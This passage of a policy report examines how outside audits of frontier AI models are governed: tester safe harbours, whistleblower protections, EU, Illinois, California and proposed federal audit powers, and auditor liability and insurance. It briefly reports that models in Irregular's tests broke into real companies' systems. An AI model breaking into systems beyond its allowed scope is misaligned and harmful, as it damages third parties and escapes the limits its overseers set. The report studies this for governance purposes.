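In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs vulnerability-reporting programmes for other companies, published a template safe harbour for good-faith AI research, though it binds only organisations that adopt it. Developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made a broader promise to give some outside evaluators free access to their models and not to take "legal or technical retaliation" over testing or publication. Evaluators must meet conditions, such as not endangering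 public safety and following the developer's disclosure procedure. The developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, so a critic with an ordinary account may get no protection.

| What the developer might do | What protects the tester | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sue | A contract, a safe harbour or the EU code | A lawsuit from someone else whom the test harmed |
| Ban the account | The EU code, for selected evaluators; few firm promises elsewhere | A ban on a tester whom the developer never approved |
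| Refuse future access | Almost nothing | Choosing a more lenient auditor next time |

Loss of future access is harder to prevent than other forms of retaliation against auditors. A court can recognise a lawsuit or a ban as retaliation, but a developer that does not renew an auditor's contract has broken no promise. A law that requires audits does not help that auditor if the developer can choose another.

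A developer's safe harbour cannot bind third parties. When models in Irregular's tests broke into real companies' systems, no agreement between Irregular and Anthropic could take away those companies' right to sue.

### Whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law. It protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and many of a developer's own engineers. Illinois's new law defines covered employees the same way, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). METR's six staff at Anthropic do this kind of work, but METR employs them, so neither law appears to protect them.

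Other laws fill part of the gap. The California Legislature's summary of SB 53 notes that existing law protects employees who report suspected violations to the authorities. That might stop METR from firing someone who reported Anthropic, but it would not stop Anthropic from withdrawing that person's access. Federal trade-secret law also gives immunity to people, including contractors and consultants, who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity may not cover someone who reports a dangerous model, because the danger may not involve a violation.

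The EU's whistleblower directive protects self-employed people and the staff of contractors and suppliers, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act.

California's AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees, but only when they report their own employer for breaking the rules on audits. In the U.S. House of Representatives, a June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had a part on whistleblower protections, but its July successor, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has none. The later bill would require licensed auditors to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give the auditing organisation an official channel, but would not help an employee whose managers disagreed.

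### Powers to compel an audit

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who picks the auditor | Security the auditor must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force | The Commission | Confidentiality and security protocols, which the Commission assesses |
| EU code of practice | In force, voluntary | The developer | Suitable security protocols |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 | The developer | Whatever the developer imposes |
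| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026; criteria due by 2028 and registry by 2029 | The developer, if it wants an audit | No fixed standard; a lapse can count against an SB 813 designation |
| FRONTIER Act | Not law; sent to committee in July 2026 | The developer; the largest must choose a licensed auditor | The developer's protocols, plus any federal rules |

Only the EU has taken the choice of auditor away from the developer. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents. If those are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

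The detailed rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for everything an employee can access, including model weights. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the Commission's tests. This keeps the test questions private without an enclave. But it also removes one of the developer's best ways to notice a thief using an expert's login, so the Commission's own security would matter much more.

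The Commission must also consider any contracts an expert has had with any AI provider in at least the previous twelve months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have all signed agreements with leading developers. These agreements do not automatically disqualify them, but if the Commission is strict, it may struggle to find experts who know the field.

The EU code is less demanding of developers. Signatories promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is about as safe as one already tested or they search early and cannot find a suitable evaluator. A shortage of auditors could therefore excuse a developer from outside evaluation.

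Illinois is the first US state to require audits. From 2028, frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they have complied with the state's law. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still owns a stake in Goodfire, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic. It is less clear whether Accenture's business with Anthropic would count as a financial interest. Developers may make auditors work on site and forbid them to take notes. The state receives a redacted copy of the report, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no Illinois body has an explicit right to the full report.

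California has made rules for AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. Lawmakers dropped audit mandates from four bills, including SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Industry groups had objected that AI auditors had no professional standards, no duty of confidentiality and no consequences for misconduct.

AB 1405 bars people from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it, which addresses the kind of conflict Bak-Coleman found in METR's assessment of Anthropic. But it applies only to audits of compliance with state law, so it might not have covered METR's assessment. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. These organisations may charge market rates but cannot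 accept a fee that depends on their findings.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would create two levels of audit:

- **Large developers:** Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework.
- **Very large developers:** Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a federally licensed auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough, and to report at least every six months.

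The licensed auditor would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the official version first. Officials could also challenge excessive redactions in the public version. These protections are stronger than those in any known 2026 access agreement. The developer would still choose and presumably pay the auditor, which would preserve the main incentive for lenient audits that the Gujarat experiment removed.

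The bill would also stop states from placing their own audit obligations on AI developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe a growing patchwork of state laws, and a single federal rule would simplify it. The bill would probably override Illinois's mandate, but California's registry might survive because it places duties on auditors rather than developers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a record from September, shows no action on the bill after its referral to committee on 23 July.

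The public also has little right to learn that an audit has gone wrong. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, which defines critical incidents narrowly. Under Illinois's rule, a developer that discovered its model weights had been stolen through an auditor would have to report the theft only if it led to death or injury. The FRONTIER Act would require a report to the government within 72 hours of any unauthorised access to the weights, whether or not anyone was hurt.

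### Who pays when an audit causes harm

None of the enacted US laws specifies in detail who must pay for an auditor's mistakes, so liability depends mostly on contracts and ordinary negligence law.

| Harm | Who could be liable now | What the FRONTIER Act would change |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor leaks a developer's secrets | The auditor, to the developer | Probably nothing, unless the leak led to a catastrophe |
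| A test damages an outsider's systems | The auditor, the developer or both, if they were careless | Nothing for ordinary damage |
| An auditor wrongly approves a dangerous model | The auditor, to its client; outsiders would find it harder to sue | Licensed auditors would be immune in most catastrophes |

Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to compensate for damage that its institutions or staff cause while performing their duties. This could include damage from a leak by Commission staff during an evaluation. It is less certain whether the EU would also have to pay for a leak by an appointed outside expert.

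Outsiders have long struggled to sue careless auditors. In 1931 New York's highest court ruled that accountants who negligently approved a company's books were not liable to a lender who had relied on those books, because accountants might otherwise owe unlimited sums to people they had never heard of. Some US states have since relaxed this rule. A hospital harmed by a wrongly approved AI model would have an even weaker link to the auditor than the lender had, since it might never have read the audit report.

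The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception would be for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so someone who lost only property could not sue the auditor. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", and an auditor who followed the bill's rules could not be guilty of it.

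The bill generally defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose thieves steal a model through an auditor's unprotected server and use it to build a cyberweapon. Under a literal reading of the bill, the careless auditor could be immune if the attack killed 60 people but not if it killed 40. The victims could still sue the developer, because the immunity covers only auditors.

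Certification can also affect the developer's liability. Pillsbury, a law firm, said a 2025 draft of SB 813 might let certified developers use their certificate as a defence in court. Under the enacted version, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This is safer for the public because a false certificate could otherwise have blocked claims from the people it misled.

### Whether penalties prevent harm

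The evidence suggests that legal penalties help only a little. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared US states that had adopted disclosure laws at different times and estimated that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by about 6%. Large fines do not guarantee better security, as ChoicePoint showed when it had another breach after being fined.

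Liability may also affect how candid auditors are. *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2001) studied US accounting firms before and after a 1995 law made them harder to sue. After the law passed, auditors were less likely to have warned about companies that later went bankrupt. Other things changed in those years, so the law may not explain the whole difference.

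Another reason a small AI auditor might respond weakly to liability is that it cannot pay for the harm it might cause. To illustrate, suppose an auditor has $3 million in assets and a 2% yearly risk of a leak that would do $1 billion of damage. Spending $500,000 a year on better security would cut that risk to 0.5%.

| Who bears the loss | Most they could lose | Expected yearly saving from better security |
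|---|---|---|
| The auditor alone | $3 million | $45,000 |
| An insurer with a $50 million policy | $50 million | $750,000 |
| Everyone affected | $1 billion | $15 million |

The improvement is worthwhile for society, but the auditor would spend $500,000 to save $45,000. Doubling the legal penalty would not change this, because the auditor would go bankrupt either way. Rules that apply before a leak, such as a required security standard and inspections, do not depend on the auditor's wealth. They also suit model theft better than damages do, because paying damages does not recover a stolen model.

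The threat of losing a licence can also influence auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. This discourages lenient reports, but it might encourage auditors to list every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to notice. A regulator may also hesitate to revoke the licence of one of only a few qualified auditors, and the threat of losing their certification did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

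### Keeping small auditors in the field

Strict liability rules could drive out the auditors with the fewest conflicts of interest. METR, a non-profit, has funding commitments of about $71 million, far less than a single $1 billion claim. Accenture could survive a lawsuit that would destroy METR, so heavy liability would favour large firms that also sell other services to developers.

Insurance is one answer. In the example above, an insurer would save $750,000 a year if the auditor improved its security, so it could offer the auditor a discount large enough to cover the cost of the improvements. This works only if the insurer can check the auditor's security and estimate the risk. AI audits have produced almost no claims data, so early policies may be expensive or exclude the worst events.

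A cap on damages would make insurance easier to sell. German law, for example, generally caps a financial auditor's liability for ordinary negligence at €16 million per audit of a listed company. The auditor can still owe damages up to the cap, but victims bear any loss above it unless they can recover it from someone else.

Immunity for auditors who act in good faith does the most to keep small auditors in business, and it removes most of the pressure from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a US law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. That law pairs immunity with a public fund for people who suffer serious injuries, but the bill creates no such fund.

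Congress could also require auditors to meet a minimum cybersecurity standard in return for the immunity. The bill would protect only auditors that held a licence when they did the work, but its licensing criteria cover methods, qualifications and independence, not the auditor's own cybersecurity. The Commerce Department could add such a standard through its regulations.
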